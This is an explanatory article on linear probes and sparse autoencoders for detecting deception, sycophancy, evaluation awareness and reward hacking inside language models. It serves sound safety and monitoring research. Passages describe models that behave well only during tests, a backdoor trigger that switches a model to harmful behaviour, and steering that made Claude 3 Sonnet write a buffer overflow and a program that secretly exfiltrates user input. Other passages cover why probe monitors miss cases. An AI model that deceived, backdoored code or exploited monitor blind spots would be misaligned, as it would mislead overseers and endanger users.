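# Linear probes and persona directions for detecting safety-relevant concepts in language models

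## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction inside a language model?

Linear probes and persona directions are two methods for detecting concepts inside a language model while it runs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into long lists of numbers and computes with them to predict what text comes next. Many concepts, from the sentiment of a film review to the truth of a statement, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores the numbers for one such concept. A persona direction measures a trait of the character the model is playing, such as a tendency to flatter.

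Safety-relevant concepts are those that bear on whether a model is safe to use, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and harmful intent in either the user or the model. Another is reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without doing it, as when a model writes code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Others are whether the model represents the conversation as a test and whether it has drifted from the Assistant, the helpful character that its developers train it to play by default.

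A model's written output is often poor evidence about these things, because a competent lie looks like an honest answer and a model that detects a test could behave well only until the test ends. The model's internal numbers are a second source of evidence. Checking them takes little extra computation, since the model already computes them and a linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number.

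### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes each layer as an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which combines and enriches the information in each vector. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

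Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so a token's vector after any layer is the sum of its original embedding and every update so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the residual stream vector for one token after one layer, so a 100-token prompt produces 8,000 activations in an 80-layer model.

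There is no reason to expect a single entry in the residual stream, say number 1,305, to stand for deception. Layers take their input from the residual stream through weighted sums, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers look for concepts in directions because such a rotation scrambles the individual entries but preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them.

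### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. An early hint came from word embeddings. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as though one fixed vector carried the difference in gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the general form. If several concepts are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and each has its own direction W₁, W₂ and so on, then the activation is

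x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the strengths to sliders that the model adjusts for each input. One argument for why networks would represent concepts as directions is that layers mostly compute weighted sums. If a concept lies along a direction, a unit in the next layer can pick it out in one step, while a more complicated code would take several.

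A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model surely needs to represent more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent these extra concepts by using the many almost perpendicular directions in high-dimensional spaces.

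The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. For two random directions, it is a sum of d small products, which are as often negative as positive and so mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of 1/√d. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, that is 1/64, which puts the angle within one degree of perpendicular. Larger cosines are rare, and the chance of one beyond ±ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N random directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with a cosine beyond ±ε is below N²e^(−dε²/2). As long as this stays under 1, some set of N directions has no such pair, so N can grow to e^(dε²/4). With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 28,000 directions if we accept angles between 84 and 96 degrees (ε = 0.1), and about ten billion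 if we accept 81 to 99 degrees (ε = 0.15).

Concepts interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a concept present at strength 10 makes the other look present at strength 1. A model can tolerate this interference if few concepts are active at once. Elhage and colleagues saw the trade-off between storing more concepts and avoiding interference in a toy network that had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were usually all active, the network represented only the two most important. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

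*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on how many dimensions a model needs to represent m concepts when at most k are active at a time. If every concept is to be read with a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. A decoder not restricted to weighted sums needs only about k log(m/k). The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly with the total number of concepts but much faster with the number active at once, especially for a linear probe.

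Researchers disagree about how much models rely on superposition, though mostly for neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Probes usually work on the residual stream, where space is more limited. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition there but doubts it for neurons.

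Not every concept fits a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and that some models use such circles to do arithmetic with days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the circle behaves like seven separate states, with no sign that the model uses the points between them.

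Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that the strong form of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, is false. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute. They recommend that every claim name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Results can depend on exactly which concept is probed. In a model of the board game Othello, probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my" versus "your" pieces reached 99%. Results can also depend on the layer. In one 28-layer model, probes for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer. The mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

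### Reading and steering

Suppose a model's activations have two numbers each, and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, represents cheerfulness. Some text produces the activation (2, 1). We measure its cheerfulness by multiplying the matching entries of the direction and the activation, then adding the products: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. This number is called the projection. On a graph, it is the distance from the origin to the foot of a perpendicular dropped from (2, 1) onto the line through the origin along the cheerfulness direction.

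Unlike reading, steering changes the activation partway through the computation, and the remaining layers then use the changed activation. Adding three units of cheerfulness changes (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. Subtracting the original two units instead gives (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed steering vectors from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) applied a similar technique to a broader range of safety-relevant behaviours.

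The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction along which the model stores it, a distinction that Garg and colleagues make precise. Suppose cheerfulness has the direction (0.6, 0.8), "cat" has the direction (1, 0), and a text about a cheerful cat contains each concept at strength 1.25. The two contributions add up to (2, 1). Projecting this onto the cheerfulness direction gives 2.0, which overstates the cheerfulness because the two directions are not perpendicular and the cat adds to the score. A probe with weights (0, 1.25) removes the cat's contribution and returns the correct 1.25. But someone who wanted to make the model more cheerful should still add (0.6, 0.8).

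Interference complicates steering in the same way. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out that if concepts share directions, pushing activations along one concept's direction inevitably disturbs the others. A large push can also produce activations that no ordinary text would, and the model's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works.

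### Three claims about a direction

A researcher who reports finding the deception direction in a model could mean three things. The first is that deception can be decoded from the activations, because a weighted sum of them separates passages that involve deception from passages that do not. The second is that the model uses the direction, so that changing it would change the output in the appropriate way. The third, which safety work also needs, is that the value of this sum predicts whether the model is about to deceive someone. Lee and colleagues distinguish the first two claims as the formation and the use of a representation, and stress that a probe alone can establish only formation.

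When a model reads a story in which a man lies to the police, the projection on a deception direction may well be high throughout, because keeping track of who is lying helps the model follow the plot. The high projection then correctly indicates that the model is representing deception. But if the user asks for a summary and the model gives an accurate one, it has deceived nobody, and a monitor that treated the high projection as a sign that the model was lying would raise a false alarm. Templeton and colleagues give the same warning about the deception-related directions they found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, noting that a model can represent lies, or be able to lie, without lying.

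Experiments also show that a model may make little use of a direction from which a concept can be decoded. Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour moves a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, and a late hour moves it towards the next. Although this shift depends on the hour, steering along the circle of weekdays hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. An equally large push along a different part of the difference between early-hour and late-hour activations changed it by one to two hours. Phrases such as "very rainy" also moved the activation along the circle about as far as the clock times did.

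Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap inside a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, to judge factual statements incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts) to break the activations into components. They ranked the components by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 components in common. Removing components that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference was smaller when they chose the components on half of the statements and removed them on the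 other half. In that test, the shared components flipped 12% of the answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, the components a probe relies on are more clearly separate from those that affect the output. For all four concepts tested, removing the components that only the probe relied on never changed the model's top prediction, though it changed the probe's score for most of the concepts. In both studies, the researchers chose the other components because the output was sensitive to them, so large effects from removing those were expected. The small effect of the probe-only components on the output is more informative, because it shows that a probe can rely heavily on parts of an activation that the model barely uses.

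*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such signals as epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations but with no causal connection to the output. A monitor could still use them. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a by-product of deception could likewise serve as a warning for as long as it kept accompanying deception. Evidence that the model uses a direction gives some reason to expect that connection to last, but whether the direction predicts deception has to be tested separately. In the story about the police, the deception direction might well help the model write the man's next line. Steering would then confirm that the model uses the direction, even though the model is not deceiving the user who asked for the line.

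## How is a linear probe built, and what does its score mean?

To build a linear probe, researchers collect texts with and without a concept and record the model's activations on them. Without changing the model, they then fit one weight for each entry of the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique for networks that classify images, training a probe at each layer to predict the picture's category. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. The paper also probed a small, untrained digit-reading network. Its random layers still cut the error from 8% to 2%, so an accurate probe does not by itself show that a network has learned anything about the concept.

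Over the next few years, researchers used probes on language models mainly to look for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Belinkov (2021) reviewed criticisms of this work in *Probing Classifiers*. Two papers from 2023 applied similar methods to honesty and truth. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran chat models on the same responses under contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the direction along which the two sets of activations differed most. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded activations on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, although truth probes fail on many other kinds of new data.

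### Labelled examples and activations

Any difference between the two groups of examples can help a probe tell them apart, so researchers often use pairs that differ only in the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B from 306 true facts. Each fact appears twice as the assistant's answer, once under a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that calls the assistant honest and once under one that calls it deceptive. They cut the last five words from each answer, so that it could still end in the truth or a lie, and recorded activations only on the remaining words. If they had also recorded activations on the system prompt, a probe could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive". But attention still carries information from the system prompt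 into the answer's activations, so the probe may detect that the model has received an instruction to deceive, whether or not it is about to follow it.

For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio compared replies that endorse a user's false claim with candid ones. In 29% of the candid examples, the user is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe that detects only agreement would misclassify them. They did not report scores on those examples separately, so agreement may still account for part of the probe's success.

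McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the examples, which at first relied too heavily on particular words. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent situations before writing requests about them, and used a simple word-counting classifier to find and discard examples whose labels were revealed by such words. The wording of the contrast seems to matter a great deal. Across 2,000 deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to the design of the system prompt, far more than to the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens.

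Real examples of misbehaviour may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. With hundreds or thousands of negative examples rather than an equally small number, their best probes caught 9 percentage points more of the spam and 3 points more of the dishonest answers at the same rate of false alarms. Adding positive examples written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell with ten or twenty times as many generated examples, apparently because the probes began to fit their style.

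The researchers then run the model on the examples and save the residual stream vector of each relevant token at one layer. They usually choose the layer by cross-validation, which means splitting the training examples into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that concepts which depend on more context take more layers to compute, though three concepts are weak evidence for a pattern. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 did almost equally well.

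### Fitting the weights

The simplest way to find the weights w is to subtract the average activation without the concept, μ₀, from the average activation with it, μ₁:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a new activation x is w·x, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A natural boundary is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose two honest responses have the activations (1, 0) and (2, 1), and two deceptive ones have (1, 3) and (2, 4). The averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 3.5), and subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the direction (0, 3). The first entry gets no weight because its average is the same in both groups. The midpoint of the second entry is 2, which gives a boundary score of 3 × 2 = 6. A new activation of (4, 2.5) scores 0 × 4 + 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, which is above the boundary, so the probe flags it as deceptive. Dividing the score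 and the boundary by the direction's length, 3, gives projections of 2.5 and 2.

Logistic regression, the main alternative, converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

The training procedure adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Writing y = 1 for a deceptive example and y = 0 for an honest one, it minimises the sum over all examples of

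−y log p(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))

usually with a penalty on large weights added. Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever whenever a boundary separates the two groups perfectly, because larger weights make every correct answer more confident. Their direction would settle on the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

For the four activations above, that direction is (−1, 2). The honest examples score −1 and 0, the deceptive ones score 5 and 6, and the boundary lies at 2.5. The new activation (4, 2.5) now scores −4 + 5 = 1, so this probe classifies it as honest. The two methods disagree because, within each group, the second entry rises with the first. Logistic regression corrects for this by subtracting some of the first entry from the second, just as the probe in the previous section removed the cat's contribution to the cheerfulness score. If the first entry measures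 an unrelated concept that also affects the second, the correction is right and the difference of means has wrongly flagged the activation as deceptive. But the correction is based on four examples whose first entries never exceeded 2, so it may not hold for the new activation, whose first entry is 4. A strong penalty on large weights would bring the direction back towards the difference of means.

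Marks and Tegmark use the same kind of case to argue that logistic regression can find a good boundary while missing the direction along which the model stores the concept. To test this, they computed directions from statements about cities and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model judged the false statements as it judged true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.55. For classifying data like the training set, Marks and Tegmark also correct the difference of means by multiplying μ₁ − μ₀ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activation entries vary together within each group. With unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups, this gives the same direction as logistic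 regression.

Zou and colleagues mostly avoided labels. They paired activations, took the differences, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. They still needed a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to identify which end of the direction corresponds to honesty, since PCA does not determine this.

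### One score per response

A probe scores each token separately, but a monitor usually needs one score for the whole response. Mean pooling averages the token scores:

(1/n)(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Since each score is a weighted sum, this equals the score of the average activation. Max pooling takes the highest token score instead.

Suppose a 100-token reply contains a five-token lie, and those five tokens score 10 while the rest score 0. Mean pooling gives the reply 0.5, which is easy to miss, and max pooling gives it 10. A harmless 100-token reply with a single token at 10 gets 0.1 from mean pooling but still gets 10 from max pooling. Max pooling also becomes less reliable as replies get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the threshold, max pooling would flag about 10% of harmless 100-token replies and 63% of harmless 1,000-token ones.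 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) introduces new kinds of probe to address the problems long inputs cause.

Other probes use only the last token, or take the highest average over any window of, say, 40 consecutive tokens. Attention pooling learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. Which method works best depends on where in the text the evidence lies. McKenzie and colleagues found that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Their best probes used every token, and last-token probes did consistently poorly. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in their final words. Last-token probes were among the best on this data, and mean-pooled probes came last. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the best method differed even among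 related topics. It was the last token for environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content. For new kinds of data, averaging may be the safer choice. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the last token of a response worked about as well as the average on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it was no more robust than a token picked at random.

### Thresholds, AUROC and base rates

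The threshold is the score above which a response counts as positive. Lowering it catches more deceptive responses but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that the probe flags. Setting it at the halfway point gives both kinds of error equal weight, though one is usually worse than the other. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for prompts unrelated to attacks. They chose it on one set of data and measured the errors on another, because a threshold tuned to the test data would make the probe look better than it is.

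Researchers often compare probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two deceptive responses score 7 and 9 and two honest ones score 3 and 8, the deceptive response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare probes whose scores are on different scales.

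A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds people would want to use. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. But at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tested as a monitor caught 55%. They concluded that such a probe should not be used alone where a false alarm would directly affect users.

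Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 responses are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of them at a 1% false positive rate. It raises 950 true alarms. But 1% of the 999,000 honest responses is 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct. The share of alarms that are correct is called precision, for which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula:

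precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the base rate (the share of cases that are positive), T is the share of positive cases that the detector catches, and F is the false positive rate. The same probe gives these results at four base rates:

| Deceptive responses per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
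| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The top row matters because many test sets, including those of McKenzie and colleagues and of Tyagi and Heimersheim, contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A probe with 99% precision on such a test could have under 10% precision in use if positives are much rarer there. AUROC does not show this drop because it does not depend on the base rate. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the probe's false positive rate would have to be below 0.095% for most alarms to be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

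The output of logistic regression needs the same adjustment before anyone reads it as a probability. If half of the training examples were deceptive, an output of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 2%.

### Checks on a probe

A probe on a model with 4,096-entry activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers. With fewer training examples than that, some weighted sum can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore uninformative, so researchers test the probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. The held-out score shows whether the probe works on more data of the same kind. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts, but their best probe reached only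 0.706 on role-playing scenarios where the lie was in the answer itself.

Another check is to shuffle the training labels at random, refit the probe and test it on correctly labelled data. This tests whether the probe's accuracy depends on the match between labels and activations, or could come from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure alone (*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, 2026). With shuffled labels, accuracy should fall to chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which probed 13 models on a task with three possible answers, it fell from 69–91% to about 33%.

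*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a medical answer is correct. Shuffling the labels reduced their AUROC from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.488 across all layers. The best layer still reached up to 0.622 with shuffled labels, because the best of many noisy results tends to be high by chance. A researcher who reports the best layer's score should therefore compare it with the best layer's score under shuffled labels. The paper concludes that its probes detect correctness and not "spurious structure", but this check can't establish that. If correct answers also tended to be shorter, a probe that measured only length would pass the check, because shuffling would also break the link between the labels and length.

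A probe's direction can also be compared with random directions. For six models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a direction that separates tests from ordinary use, with an AUROC of at least 0.7, with random directions that stayed near 0.5 at every layer. The closeness of each random direction's score to 0.5 is more informative than their average, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so random directions average 0.5 on any data. Individual random directions can score further from 0.5 when the two cases differ greatly in their activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a probe that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a secret trigger had switched a model into harmful behaviour. The probe's developers argued that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have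 separated the two cases. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its particular direction represents harmful intent.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Because the labels are fixed, a probe that memorises them also does well on new sentences that contain the same words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of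 4.5 points. The neural network was far better at memorising but barely more accurate on the real task, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes when they work.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word make random labels easy to learn, so control accuracy also depends on the activations. A control task can still be useful when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same position.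 All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

A text-only baseline shows how well a simple classifier can do using only the words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 54.6%, so most of the probe's accuracy was achievable without the model's activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) makes the same comparison for probes that detect harmful requests, using a classifier that counts short word sequences. One of the probes scored 99.6% on familiar data but 29.5% on another collection of harmful requests, as one might expect if it had learned the typical wording of its training set.

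The baseline must be given the same text as the model. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, the honest and deceptive answers use identical words, so a classifier given only the answers could do no better than chance. A classifier given the whole conversation would be perfect, because the system prompt contains the label. The second classifier is the fair baseline, because the activations on the answer also depend on the whole conversation.

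## What did sparse autoencoders find in Claude 3 Sonnet?

To build a linear probe, researchers choose a concept in advance and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns many directions from unlabelled text, and researchers work out afterwards which concepts they correspond to. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Until then, researchers had mostly applied SAEs to much smaller models. The team found directions related to deception, sycophancy, insecure code and power-seeking, and pushing the model's activations along some of these directions changed its behaviour to match.

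### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with two layers. The encoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature. The strength of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

where eᵢ is a vector of weights, aᵢ is a constant, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Apart from the ReLU, this is the same calculation that a linear probe performs. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature and adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths:

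x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to minimise the average, over a large number of activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalises errors in reconstruction, and the term multiplied by λ penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in that term, making every strength tiny and every direction very long would avoid the penalty.

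The cheerful cat from earlier has the activation (2, 1). An SAE might have features for cheerfulness, cats and rain, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Because these are three directions in two dimensions, many combinations of strengths reconstruct the activation exactly. Strengths of 1.25, 1.25 and 0 give (2, 1), and so do 0.25, 2.45 and 1. The first set adds up to 2.5 and the second to 3.7, so the penalty is lower when rain is left out. Encoder weights of (0, 1.25), (1, −0.75) and (−1, 0.5) would produce the first set. Their weighted sums are 1.25, 1.25 and −1.5, and the ReLU turns the −1.5 into zero.

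The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, a problem called shrinkage. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 is present at strength s, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so the SAE would underestimate such a feature's strength by 2.5, or give it as zero if the true strength were below 2.5. For comparison, they normalised the activations so that a typical one would have length 64 in a model with 4,096-entry activations. They believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs, and it may cause a detector to miss faint traces of a concept.

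### Three autoencoders for one layer

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They trained three SAEs on these activations, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest SAE with about 12 million working features.

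The variance that an SAE fails to explain can greatly affect how well the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a model's activations at one layer are replaced with reconstructions from the best SAEs of the time, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

The autoencoders' training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and contained no images or conversations in Sonnet's chat format. Many features still responded to images and conversations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was active on photographs of the bridge and on descriptions of it in Chinese, Russian and Greek.

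### Do the features match their labels?

Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that a feature is specific, meaning that the concept is present whenever the feature is active. They asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the words on which it is active). Strong activations scored consistently well, but weak ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The four features were deliberately chosen for their simple meanings, so these results may be better than average, but randomly chosen features were also more specific than neurons in the preceding layer.

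A feature used for monitoring also has to be sensitive, meaning that it is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure and did only basic checks. A highly specific feature could still miss most cases, partly because larger SAEs split concepts into finer ones. The smallest SAE has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. The largest SAE similarly has separate features for people fooling others, institutions misleading the public, people lying about what they have done, and people being deceived. Someone monitoring only one of these could miss a lie that activates another.

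To test whether features affect behaviour, the researchers clamped them, which means holding a feature's strength at a chosen value c for every token. They left the unexplained part of each activation alone. If the feature's direction has length 1, clamping therefore replaces x with

x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Clamping is steering with a push that varies from token to token so that the feature always has the same strength. Interesting results usually required values beyond any in the SAE's training data, often five times the maximum. The researchers suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while clamping changes only one. At about 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

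Such large pushes show what a direction can do to the output, but they are weaker evidence of what it does at ordinary strengths. Setting a feature to zero where it is naturally active is a more direct test. Templeton and colleagues did this while Sonnet was naming the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature ranked only 97th by activity and the Lakers feature 70th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activity and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it is still a reason not to treat a list of a model's most active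 features as an explanation of its answer.

### Searching for safety-relevant features

There were millions of features, too many to read through, so the researchers searched with prompts. The most active features on a single prompt often reflect punctuation, syntax or particular words. To filter these out, the researchers used several prompts about a concept and kept only the features active on all of them. They then discarded any that were also active on prompts without the concept. Finally, they examined the remaining features using labels written by a language model and the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

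In one search, the positive prompts asked the model about itself, such as how it was feeling, and the negative prompt asked about the weather. The features left after this comparison included ones for insincere replies of "I'm fine", for ghosts and souls, and for artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Templeton and colleagues caution that the last feature does not imply malicious goals, since the model might use it to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

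The researchers found the unsafe-code feature by fitting a linear classifier to the feature strengths on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. They then tested it on a short C program that copies text. Sonnet normally reserved the extra byte of memory that C requires and released the memory afterwards. When they clamped the feature to five times its maximum, the model did neither, leaving a security flaw called a buffer overflow. A related feature was active on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and on images of hidden cameras. Clamping it made Sonnet write a program that secretly sent the user's input over a network connection.

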